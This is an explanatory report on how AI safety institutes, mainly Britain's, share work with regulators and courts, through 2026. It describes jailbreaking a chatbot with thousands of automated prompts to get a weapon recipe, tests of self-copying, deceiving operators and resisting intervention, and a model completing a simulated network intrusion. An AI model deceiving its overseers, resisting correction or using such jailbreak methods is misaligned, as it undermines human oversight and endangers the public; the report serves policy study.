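# How government AI safety institutes divide their work with sector regulators

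## What AI safety institutes, sector regulators and courts each do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and governments in Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and elsewhere have since set up their own. Most cannot make rules, fine companies or stop sales. Older public bodies hold those powers, including the courts and the regulators for medicines, banking, broadcasting and data protection. A single AI system can concern all of these bodies at once, and governments have not always settled which body deals with which problem.

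### Institutes

Institutes do most of their work through evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined person can make it do. In 2026 The New York Times described a session at Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, in which four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused a direct request, so they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute passes such findings to the developer, whose engineers try to fix the weakness and report back. In a human uplift study, one of the methods the institute set out in 2024, researchers assess how much further a malicious person could get with an AI system than with ordinary tools such as internet search.

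Most of this effort goes into frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models of their time, though nobody has fixed the boundary. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) connects the institutes' focus with the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The signatories had in mind highly capable general-purpose models, plus some narrower systems, that match or exceed the best of the day. On that definition, a model leaves the frontier once enough better ones appear, even if its number of users is still growing. A cheap model two years behind the leaders might be used in thousands of hospital or banking products without ever drawing an institute's attention.

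Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before release, while its developer can still change it or hold it back. The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. By May 2026 its staff had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which let testers see what the underlying model could do. Testing this early is limited because nobody yet knows which products other companies will build on the model or who will use them.

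AI safety institutes test models by voluntary agreement with developers, who have no legal duty to give them access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe the British institute as reliant on the goodwill of the leading companies. When the American developer Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, as The New York Times reported. But Anthropic could have refused, and the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their models. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and the company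 disagree about safety. At the end of November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be open and offering them the institute's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

An institute largely decides for itself when to start work, within the range of questions ministers have authorised it to deal with, but it cannot order anyone to do anything. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated that the new institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one. A company therefore gains no licence by passing the institute's tests, and can still release a model that does badly.

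### Regulators and courts

A sector regulator is a public body with legal powers over one field. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) covers drugs and medical devices, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covers how financial firms treat customers, and Ofcom covers broadcasting, telecoms and online safety. Cross-sector regulators enforce one kind of law, such as data protection or equality law, in every field. Both kinds of regulator have statutory powers, meaning powers that come from legislation.

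Regulators must decide on applications, such as a company's request for approval to sell a new medicine. Legislation also requires bank regulators to supervise banks continuously. Complaints and accident reports prompt investigations, and a regulator can usually open one on its own initiative. Depending on its legislation, it can demand documents, impose conditions, levy fines, order a recall or withdraw a firm's permission to trade.

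Sector regulators have legal powers, but they can take up a problem only if a law covers it, however serious it is. Safety institute staff may study almost any danger from advanced AI but cannot compel anyone to do anything about it.

Courts can act only when someone brings a case, such as an injured person, a competitor, a regulator or a prosecutor. The court then decides that dispute, usually after the harm has happened, and can award compensation, forbid conduct or, in criminal cases, punish. Litigation can also force a company to hand over internal documents that no institute could demand. A ruling binds only the parties, but other companies read it, and in common-law countries lower courts have to follow the rulings of higher ones. Courts also supervise regulators. A person can ask a judge to rule that a regulator exceeded its powers or neglected a statutory duty.

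### Model, product and use

A general-purpose AI model makes the division of labour harder because it does not belong to a single field, the way a heart valve belongs to medicine. Its developer trains it once, and other companies build products on it by adding instructions, data, filters and an interface. Organisations and individuals then use those products in ways that neither company may have planned.

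When a patient receives dangerous advice from an AI product, the fault may lie with the model's developer, the product's maker or the clinic. The model may have invented a drug dose, as it would have in any product. The model may have been sound, but the product's maker had loaded it with out-of-date guidelines. Or both may have worked as intended, but the clinic used a note-taking tool to decide which patients needed a doctor. The patient sees the same bad advice in each case, so an investigator needs information from all three parties to find the cause, and each has a reason to blame the other two. The British government's founding paper for its institute described safety as a shared responsibility, in particular between those who develop AI systems and those who deploy them. That is reasonable, but it leaves open who pays when each of them caused part of the harm.

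AI safety institutes focus mainly on models, while regulators focus mainly on products and their use. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected to this arrangement in *Safety first?*, which argued that Britain's AI Safety Institute was failing to provide proper assurance that systems were safe, and that it should work with sector regulators to evaluate systems where people use them. A model that performs well in a laboratory can still fail on a hospital ward, where patients are frightened and staff are rushed.

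Central testing suits dangers that come from the model itself, because these carry over into every product built on it. If testers can extract a recipe for anthrax from a model, a banking app built on it may contain the same knowledge, and it makes little sense for a banking regulator to search for it. Testing the model once costs less than testing every product. Some tests also need secret knowledge about weapons, which is why the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology thought that only governments could run them. But central testing is a poor way to find faults that appear only in a particular setting.

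### One chatbot in a clinic, a bank and a teenager's pocket

When a Californian company releases a general-purpose chatbot in Britain, the AI Security Institute may already have tested it, if the company agreed, and may have looked closely at the risks of biological weapons and hacking.

A doctors' practice buys a tool, built on a chatbot's model, that reads patients' messages and ranks them by urgency. The maker sells it for a medical purpose, so the law is likely to treat it as a medical device, which would let the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator, ask for evidence and take the tool off the market. If a doctor at the practice instead types a patient's symptoms into the ordinary chatbot, nobody has sold a medical device, because the developer never offered the chatbot for diagnosis. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health providers in England, can ask how the practice controls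 such tools, and the General Medical Council can examine the doctor's conduct. In either case, the data protection regulator can act if patient records went to the developer unlawfully, and an injured patient can sue.

The chatbot also answers questions in a bank's app, and it wrongly tells a customer in debt that missed payments will not affect her. The FCA can fine the bank and require it to compensate customers, whichever company supplied the model, but this does not give the FCA general authority over the developer. The customer can also complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles individual disputes. If the bank used the same model to screen loan applications and the model rejected applicants from one ethnic group more often, the Equality and Human Rights Commission would have grounds to look into it.

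The third user is a fifteen-year-old who has been talking to the chatbot about self-harm for weeks. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 and can fine a company up to a tenth of its worldwide revenue. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services where users see one another's posts, so the 2023 version may not fully cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time. The data protection regulator has rules on children's data. Beyond that, the family may have to persuade a court that the developer owed their child a duty of care and that the chatbot caused the harm.

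Regulators have the most control over the clinic and the bank, because these organisations already answer to them and stand between the model and the person, whereas no such organisation stands between the model and the teenager. If the fault lies in the model, fining the bank does nothing for the clinic unless the FCA tells the MHRA. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration would handle the clinic, federal and state banking regulators would handle the bank, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would handle the teenager's case. In the EU, the product in the clinic could also fall to a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks products on sale and can order their correction or withdrawal.

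### The first institutes

The 2024 study by Araujo and colleagues is the standard early description of the institutes, though it is now dated. They counted seven jurisdictions with something like an institute and treated three of them, Britain, the United States and Japan, as a "first wave" with a common design. All three institutes were governmental and technical, focused on the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers. They did research, helped develop standards, and worked with other governments and companies, and evaluation was part of all this work. In practice the three differed a good deal. At that point, only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The American institute had mostly described its plans, and the Japanese had announced that their institute would do no research and development of its own.

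Araujo and colleagues defended the narrow design. They argued that AI would affect every sector and that sector agencies would handle those effects better. They still supported a dedicated body for the most advanced models, which changed faster than ordinary government could follow. In their view, keeping regulation out of the institutes spared them bureaucracy and political fights, and made companies easier to work with. They conceded a case for combining expertise and enforcement in one agency, because rules might then be technically sounder. Their discussion of overlap dealt mainly with standards bodies and international organisations, and they said little about how a finding would get from an institute to a hospital or banking regulator.

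One proposed explanation for voluntary access is that companies probably cooperated partly because refusing might bring stronger enforcement. In 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicly removed much of that threat when he said of AI models, "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Yet Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with his department the following year. Fear of regulation cannot have been the whole reason, though it may have mattered more in London than in Washington.

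### The institutes in late 2026

Names and hosts have changed since the study. In July 2026 the British government broke up the department that housed the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and online safety moved to the department for culture and media. Chatbot testing and policy on children's online safety now fall under different ministers.

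The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It formally remains part of NIST. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to manage it jointly, and according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), its staff were reporting to the White House by November.

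Because arrangements move this quickly, the table dates each entry. The entries for Japan and India go back to the founding of their institutes.

| Institute | Host body | Legal basis | Enforcement powers | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Government policy, no statute | None | November 2026 |
| US: CAISSI | NIST, Department of Commerce; White House officials reportedly share control | Directions of the Commerce Secretary; voluntary agreements | None | November 2026 |
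| EU: AI Office | European Commission | EU AI Act | Yes, over general-purpose AI models | August 2026 |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Government decision | None | 2024 |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body | AI Basic Act | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the Act | January 2026 |
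| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | None | Early 2026 |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Government programme | None | 2025 |

Unlike most AI safety institutes, the EU AI Office has regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues wrote that it regulates the whole European AI market. This overstates its role because the EU AI Act leaves most products to national authorities. South Korea's institute has a basis in legislation, but that does not by itself give it power over companies.

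### Four questions about any division of the work

Four questions bring out how a government has divided the work in a particular case, and whether the division holds.

1. Who chose the questions? It may be a minister, a legislature, or an institute's director working within a broad mission. Where access is voluntary, developers have a say too, because they decide which models to hand over, when, and on what terms.

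2. By what criteria? Staff might rank risks by severity, or by whether a workable test exists, or by whether another body already covers the ground. British ministers gave their institute one such rule in 2023, telling it to concentrate on research that others could not or did not take forward. Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes publish their order of priorities with the reasons. Without that, an outsider cannot tell a risk that the staff judged minor from one that nobody considered.

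3. How do findings get to a body that can act on them? Passing a question or finding to another body in the expectation that it will act is a referral, and it can be formal or as loose as a phone call. The British founding paper promised that the institute would share findings with regulators "appropriately", and created no duty to refer a finding or to answer one. The institute keeps much of its research private, and ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American centre had stopped publishing its own.

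4. Who answers for what is left out? The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. A regulator with a statutory duty can also find itself in court for neglecting it. An institute with no such duty gives a claimant very little to argue from. In the teenager's case the institute could reply that it studies other dangers, and Ofcom that its Act does not reach the conversation, and both could be right.

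## How the UK institute chose which AI risks to study

Ministers set out the British institute's remit in a policy paper, and Parliament has never defined it in law. A minister can therefore change the remit with a speech, as one did in February 2025. The paper and the speech both influenced which risks the institute was studying in late 2026, but its own staff had a larger influence.

### The founding paper

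The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier in 2023. Michelle Donelan, then the science and technology secretary, presented the founding paper to Parliament that November. In it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, which could justify work on almost anything. The paper did set firm limits on the institute's powers. It would not regulate AI, certify systems, make release decisions or determine what the government regulated.

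Within that mission, the department expected early evaluations to cover four areas:

1. Dual-use capabilities are abilities that serve both honest users and malicious ones. Testers would look at help with hacking, with biology and chemistry, with acquiring weapons, and with persuasion and large-scale disinformation.
2. Societal impacts included psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions.
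3. System safety and security concerned safeguards, and whether a determined attacker could get past them.
4. Loss of control covered a system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human attempts to intervene. The department also thought that evaluators might track whether AI systems could help to build more powerful ones.

Societal impacts were harder to test before release than the other three. Testers can check a model for weapons knowledge before anyone outside the company has used it, but a chatbot's psychological effect depends on how people use it over months. The department accepted that some of this work would have to happen after release, using usage data and incident reports. It listed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (a government advisory unit), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two academic programmes as sources of existing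 research to build on. It named no regulator there, although several regulators already had legal powers over discrimination and privacy.

The institute planned to choose its work by two rules. It would avoid duplicating the work of other organisations, inside or outside government, and it would concentrate on research that academia and industry could not or did not take forward. The rules are easy to apply to biological weapons, because few outsiders have the secret knowledge that the tests need. They are much harder to apply to bias. University researchers had published on biased AI for years, which counted against the institute doing more. But few of them could test an unreleased model, and a regulator's legal power over discrimination does not give it the staff or the access to test one either. The paper did not say whether a risk counted as covered when others were legally responsible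 for it or when others were testing for it.

The department also suggested measures that would have tied the institute closely to regulators. Academics and the public might get a clear way to report harms from AI systems already in use. Companies might get a way to disclose information to bodies responsible for public safety where existing regulators did not provide one. Parts of government that lacked technical knowledge might get support. Together these measures would have made the institute a clearing house between developers and regulators, but the department listed them only as possibilities, without setting dates or placing a duty on anyone.

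### What the government expected of regulators

The government published its plan for regulators before it set up the institute. In a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, it decided against a single AI regulator and asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. At first it placed no new legal duty on them to do so. The institute's work was meant to inform and complement this approach.

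The approach suits a product with one purpose, such as a medical device. It works less well for a fault in a model that hundreds of products are built on, because a principle gives a regulator no authority over a company that the regulator's legislation does not cover.

The government created the Central AI Risk Function, a team in the science department, to identify and assess AI risks across the economy. According to the institute's founding paper, the institute would give such teams current information from the frontier of AI development so that the regulatory framework could keep up. Test results were therefore meant to reach regulators through policy officials. A finding might not reach them if the institute judged it too sensitive to share, or if officials saw no need for anyone to act on it.

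Ofcom, the data protection regulator and the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition and consumer law, also set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the FCA joined the following year. The four use it to share information and run joint projects on digital matters, including AI. The forum has no legal powers, so each member still acts under its own legislation. The institute is not a member, and neither are the medicines regulator and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, whose absence matters for AI in hospitals and for discrimination.

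British regulators that expect to exchange sensitive material regularly often sign a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what each will share and how the other must protect it. Such an agreement would be especially useful for the institute, because much of what it knows comes from developers who gave access voluntarily and could withdraw it. A regulator that received a confidential test result might want to use it as evidence against the company that had cooperated. Unless the institute and the regulator have agreed beforehand how to handle this, the institute's easiest course is to share the result only with the developer.

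### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then science and technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the risks the new name was meant to reflect: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

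The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's first subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from", whether open or closed. (The developer of an open model publishes the files needed to run it.) He named the institute's partners as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre.

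In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle gave two reasons for leaving bias and free speech out of the institute's work. He said that the change matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, and that its staff were scientists who should not act as politicians by deciding what counted as bias.

The second reason is only partly persuasive. Unelected testers should not decide how large a difference in treatment the law should tolerate, because that is a political and legal question. But scientists can measure whether a model scores the same job application lower when the applicant's name changes, and they can report the gap without judging whether it is acceptable. The institute does much the same for weapons, measuring how much a model helps and leaving ministers to decide how much help is too much.

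The timing may explain some of the emphasis. At the same conference on the same day, JD Vance, the American vice-president, accused European governments of suppressing speech. The US government would have welcomed an assurance that British officials were not policing what American chatbots said. Freedom of speech, which Kyle ruled out, had not been among the institute's four areas in 2023.

Ministers and the institute's leaders played down how much had changed. In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, made the same point in Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. That may be a fair account of how most staff spent their time, but it does not fit the founding paper, which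 included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in one of its four evaluation areas. In SC UK's *More Than a Name*, a government spokesperson came closer to acknowledging a change by describing the mandate as "now crystal clear". Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work did not "centre on" these subjects, which is looser than a ban, so a researcher who found bias while testing for something else could presumably still record it.

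### The regulators left with bias and free speech

Several regulators already had powers over discrimination. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act 2010, and people can bring their own claims to courts and employment tribunals. The data protection regulator can act when an organisation processes personal data unfairly, including in automated decisions. Like the FCA's powers over lenders, these powers mostly apply to the organisation that uses a model, not its developer.

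Freedom of speech has no regulator of its own. Ofcom must consider free expression when it enforces broadcasting and online safety law, and the Office for Students deals with speech at universities in England. The Human Rights Act 1998 protects expression mainly against public bodies. If a private company's chatbot quietly favoured one party's account of a political dispute, it is unclear which British regulator would have the power to object.

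Kyle did not pass these questions to any of those bodies. He said in a written statement that his department dealt with them "in other places", through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported projects to reduce bias in AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which means checking and showing that a system does what its maker claims. His letter to Onwurah gave the same two examples. Neither document mentions a regulator, a transfer of findings or a deadline for anyone to reply. Officials may have spoken to the regulators without announcing it, and the equality and data protection regulators had helped with the Fairness Innovation Challenge. But a competition for projects is a poor substitute for a referral, because it can produce better tools without anyone having to investigate a complaint.

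A defender of the decision could answer that the institute had never held legal responsibility for discrimination, so Kyle had nothing to refer to the regulators and their duties did not change. But the regulators lost a possible source of evidence. Suppose that one widely used model marks down people with foreign names, and that forty lenders have built it into their software. Each lender sees a slight pattern in its own data, or does not look. A body with access to the model could find the fault once and warn the regulators of all forty, but in February 2025 a minister told the institute that this was somebody else's job.

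Kyle gave criminal misuse a new team and a named ministry to work with. That ministry is responsible for policing policy, so it has a reason to ask what the team has found. For bias, by contrast, he named programmes inside his own department, which the government abolished in July 2026. In the same reorganisation, the government moved the Office for Equality and Opportunity from the Cabinet Office to the housing and local government ministry. *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, from BCS, the professional body for computing, described one function, meant to build public trust and safety in AI across the economy, whose new place in government had not yet been announced.

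### The research agenda and its criteria

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* is the fullest public account of what the institute works on. It dates from 2025, after the institute changed its name, and was still on its website in June 2026. When choosing a subject, staff say they look for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse, and remedies that a government research body is best placed to deliver. The last consideration developed from the 2023 rule about work that others could not or did not do.

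Six risk areas followed from this:

- Cyber misuse, for which the institute had built more than 80 automated evaluations.
- Dual-use science, the risk that a model's skill in biology or chemistry could help someone make a weapon. The institute keeps the details out of the public agenda.
- Criminal misuse, the area that Kyle added.
- Autonomous systems, including 50 tasks that test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet.
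- Societal resilience, meaning risks that appear as many people and organisations come to depend on AI.
- Human influence, which covers AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people.

The institute's tests on crime followed from a minister's decision. With other parts of government, the institute wrote a set of requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to run an embezzlement scheme without the auditors noticing. Staff reworded each request many times and put the versions to a range of models. Another language model then sorted the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. The institute acknowledged that the method covered only text, used requests without follow-up, and measured whether models would help but not whether the help would have worked. It planned to send the results to developers, who could train their models to refuse more reliably, and to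 government partners deciding where law enforcement should put its resources.

By publishing its criteria, the institute has improved on its position in 2023. Araujo and colleagues had suggested that institutes publish their order of priorities with reasons, and the agenda does so only in part. It omits how much each consideration counts and which subjects were narrowly excluded. Bias, for example, can do widespread harm, which would favour including it. But it also appears in old and simple systems, so the most advanced models may not make it much worse, and universities can study it without government help. Those are reasonable grounds for leaving it out, but neither Kyle nor the institute gave them. Kyle instead cited public expectations and the proper role of scientists.

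Staff say they may revise the list as they gather views from government, society and the national security community on emerging risks. Government priorities also shape their future research topics. The people closest to these decisions came largely from security work and AI companies. In June 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *About*, the interim director was a former chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the chief technology officer, who also advised the prime minister on AI, had worked at OpenAI. The institute described its advisory board as leaders in national security and machine learning. People with that experience are well qualified to judge the risk of a cyber-attack, but they are less likely to have long experience of handling complaints from patients or borrowers.

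The agenda also lists three main ways the institute's research has an effect: informing decision-makers in the British and American governments, national security partners and other institutes; turning findings into standards and protocols; and working directly with developers to fix weaknesses. Regulators could benefit from any of these, as part of government or as readers of the standards, but the description of the three does not mention them. In 2023, however, the department had listed regulators among those the institute would share its findings with.

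### Societal topics that survived

Bias was the topic the UK institute most clearly dropped in 2025. Much of the rest of its old societal area continued under new headings, and in one respect that work grew.

| Topic in the 2023 paper | Place in the 2025 agenda | UK bodies with relevant legal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | No area of its own | Equality and Human Rights Commission, data protection regulator, sector regulators, courts and tribunals |
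| Privacy harms | Only in passing, in work on AI that tricks people into giving up personal information | Data protection regulator |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Human influence | Competition and Markets Authority for unfair selling; Ofcom in part |
| Psychological impacts | Human influence, including emotional bonds with chatbots | No single body |
| Effects on democracy and trust | Partly in human influence and societal resilience | Ofcom and the Electoral Commission, each in part |

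The human influence team mostly runs studies with volunteers. In one, a human or AI player tries to work out another player's gender from a conversation in which that player may be lying. Repeated rounds show how well an AI can deceive people and tell when they are deceiving it. The team also surveyed more than a thousand people, and most British respondents thought AI systems should disclose that they are not human. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released RealityTest, a set of text and speech tests in five languages that check whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks.

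The institute probably kept the subject because it fits a security remit as well as a social one. The institute says that expertise on influence helps it to study fraudsters and hackers who trick their victims, and it treats an AI's ability to deceive people as a step towards losing control of the AI. The team also wants to know whether AI systems subtly steer their users for commercial or political ends, and whether their advice on health, relationships or careers leaves people better or worse off. The question about steering users is close to the political issues that Kyle had told Parliament were not the institute's focus.

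Societal resilience was a new activity in 2025, and it overlaps with regulators' fields more than anything in the 2023 list. Staff planned to use data, interviews and case studies to track how businesses and individuals use AI, concentrating on sectors where people encounter AI without being able to control it or consent to it. They wanted to model dangers including market instability caused by many AI agents reacting to one another, unreliable outputs that damage people's health, and essential services becoming dependent on AI. Financial, medical and infrastructure regulators already have duties in these areas. The institute planned to develop remedies with experts inside and outside government, which could well include the regulators, but the agenda does not specify which side would approach the other.

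### Science department or Cabinet Office

The AI Security Institute is part of the Cabinet Office, which took over responsibility for it when the prime minister broke up the science department in July 2026. The government's page for the institute listed it there by 18 November, but at the end of that month the institute's own website still described it as a research organisation within the science department.

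The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, published in July, stated that responsibility for the institute would pass to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new body that combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. The official fact sheet on the reorganisation named the Cabinet Office instead. The Institute for Government, a think tank, placed responsibility for AI in both. The difference matters little in practice because the institute is close to the prime minister either way. The new office also contains an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, which directs the government's AI strategy and is responsible for spreading AI through the public sector.

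Ministers and officials at the centre of government now answer for the institute in public. In September, after a report that Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute, a Cabinet Office spokesperson defended its record in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. By then the AI safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, was attending Cabinet. The institute has gained access to the prime minister that few regulators have, but it has moved away from the ministries that write the laws regulators enforce. Before July 2026, a single secretary of state oversaw both the institute and online safety policy, and could have told the two teams to talk to each other.

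### The letter of 29 November 2026

Four months after the move, the institute used that access to warn the prime minister about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then builds the next. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), wrote that the prospect of this happening without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Their main conclusion was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though they remained "highly uncertain".

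The business publication Inc. Russia gave a longer account of the evidence. According to the letter, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents whose daily output equalled almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors acknowledged that much of this came from the companies' own estimates. They also gave reasons why progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and new training data, and AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results.

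They also worried about partial automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and a mistake that gets through could carry into the next generation of models. Companies were also using their strongest models internally for months before release, and might never sell some of them. Governments could then learn what the technology can do long after the companies do. Models that are never released are a difficulty for an institute that tests models before release.

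The founding paper had already suggested tracking whether AI could help to create more powerful AI, so the directors were reporting on a subject that ministers had authorised three years earlier. This time the government responded faster and at a higher level. On 30 November, the day after the letter was dated, Burnham quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question prime ministers. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that he promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek human control "at every level" of AI development.

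10 Downing Street set out four guardrails on which Burnham wanted international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and is kept out of the hands of people who would misuse it. The institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. According to Inc. Russia, the draft standards would be voluntary and cover the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

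Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, to pursue the benefits of AI while managing it safely. Such a committee could settle some of the questions that the reorganisation had spread across ministries, such as which ministry should pursue a finding about chatbots and discrimination. Ministers cannot normally tell an independent regulator how to decide a case, but they can ask it for advice or propose a change to its powers. The announcement did not name the other members or explain how a regulator could raise a matter with the committee.

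The institute does not focus on discrimination, which several regulators cover. It pays close attention to recursive self-improvement, the subject of the directors' letter, but no British regulator has general powers over how an AI company conducts its own research. Eleven days before the letter, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak controls on training and internal use among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The first gap on the list was that nobody had defined which harms and levels of risk were acceptable.

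## AI hacking ability and Britain's financial regulators

Finance is probably the British sector best prepared to use the AI Security Institute's work. Its regulators have wide legal powers, its firms have defended against hackers for decades, and hacking is one of the institute's main subjects. In April 2026 the institute published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public. Over the next eight months the regulators issued a joint statement, drafted guidance and planned a stress test with such models in mind.

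### What the institute measured

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covered two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Because each challenge tests only one skill, the institute had also built a simulated company network in which an intruder needs 32 steps to take full control, an attack it estimated would take people about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

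The simulated network was an easier target than a real one because it had no active defenders, lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but that it was not yet known whether it could succeed against well-defended ones. Large banks' systems ought to be in the second group. But Mythos was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on computing, so a well-funded attacker might achieve more with it.

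The figures went out of date within weeks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reported in May that a newer version of Mythos had completed all of the institute's attack simulations. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. Regulators needed regular results because a single warning in April would have misled them by the summer.

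### What the authorities asked of banks

The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, oversees the stability of the financial system, and its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The FCA also sets resilience rules for the firms it supervises. The Treasury, the finance ministry, leads the government's work on the sector's resilience. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, advises all kinds of organisations on cyber defence.

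The regulators began to respond in April. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that leaders from the Bank, the Treasury, the FCA and the NCSC would discuss Mythos the following week at the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank chairs jointly with UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Kanishka Narayan, then AI minister, said the government had already acted on the institute's findings, but he gave no details in the report. In May CMORG brought firms and authorities together with the NCSC and the institute, and then ran a webinar for firms.

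On 15 May, 38 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA issued a joint statement. In the text that the FCA (2026) published, they asked firms to take these steps:

- Boards and senior managers should understand the risks well enough to direct spending, including on old systems that their makers no longer support.
- Firms should find, rank and fix software weaknesses faster and in greater numbers, with automation where appropriate.
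- They should know which outside software and services their networks depend on, including open-source software, and be ready to fix weaknesses that others discover there.
- They should restrict access to their systems and consider AI-enabled defences.
- They should be able to recover quickly from an attack.

The authorities referred firms to the NCSC and CMORG for further advice and did not name the institute. They also made a stronger claim than the institute had, writing that current models' hacking abilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and left out the institute's warning that its simulated networks had no defenders. A bank's board reading only the statement could not have known how much of the evidence came from undefended targets.

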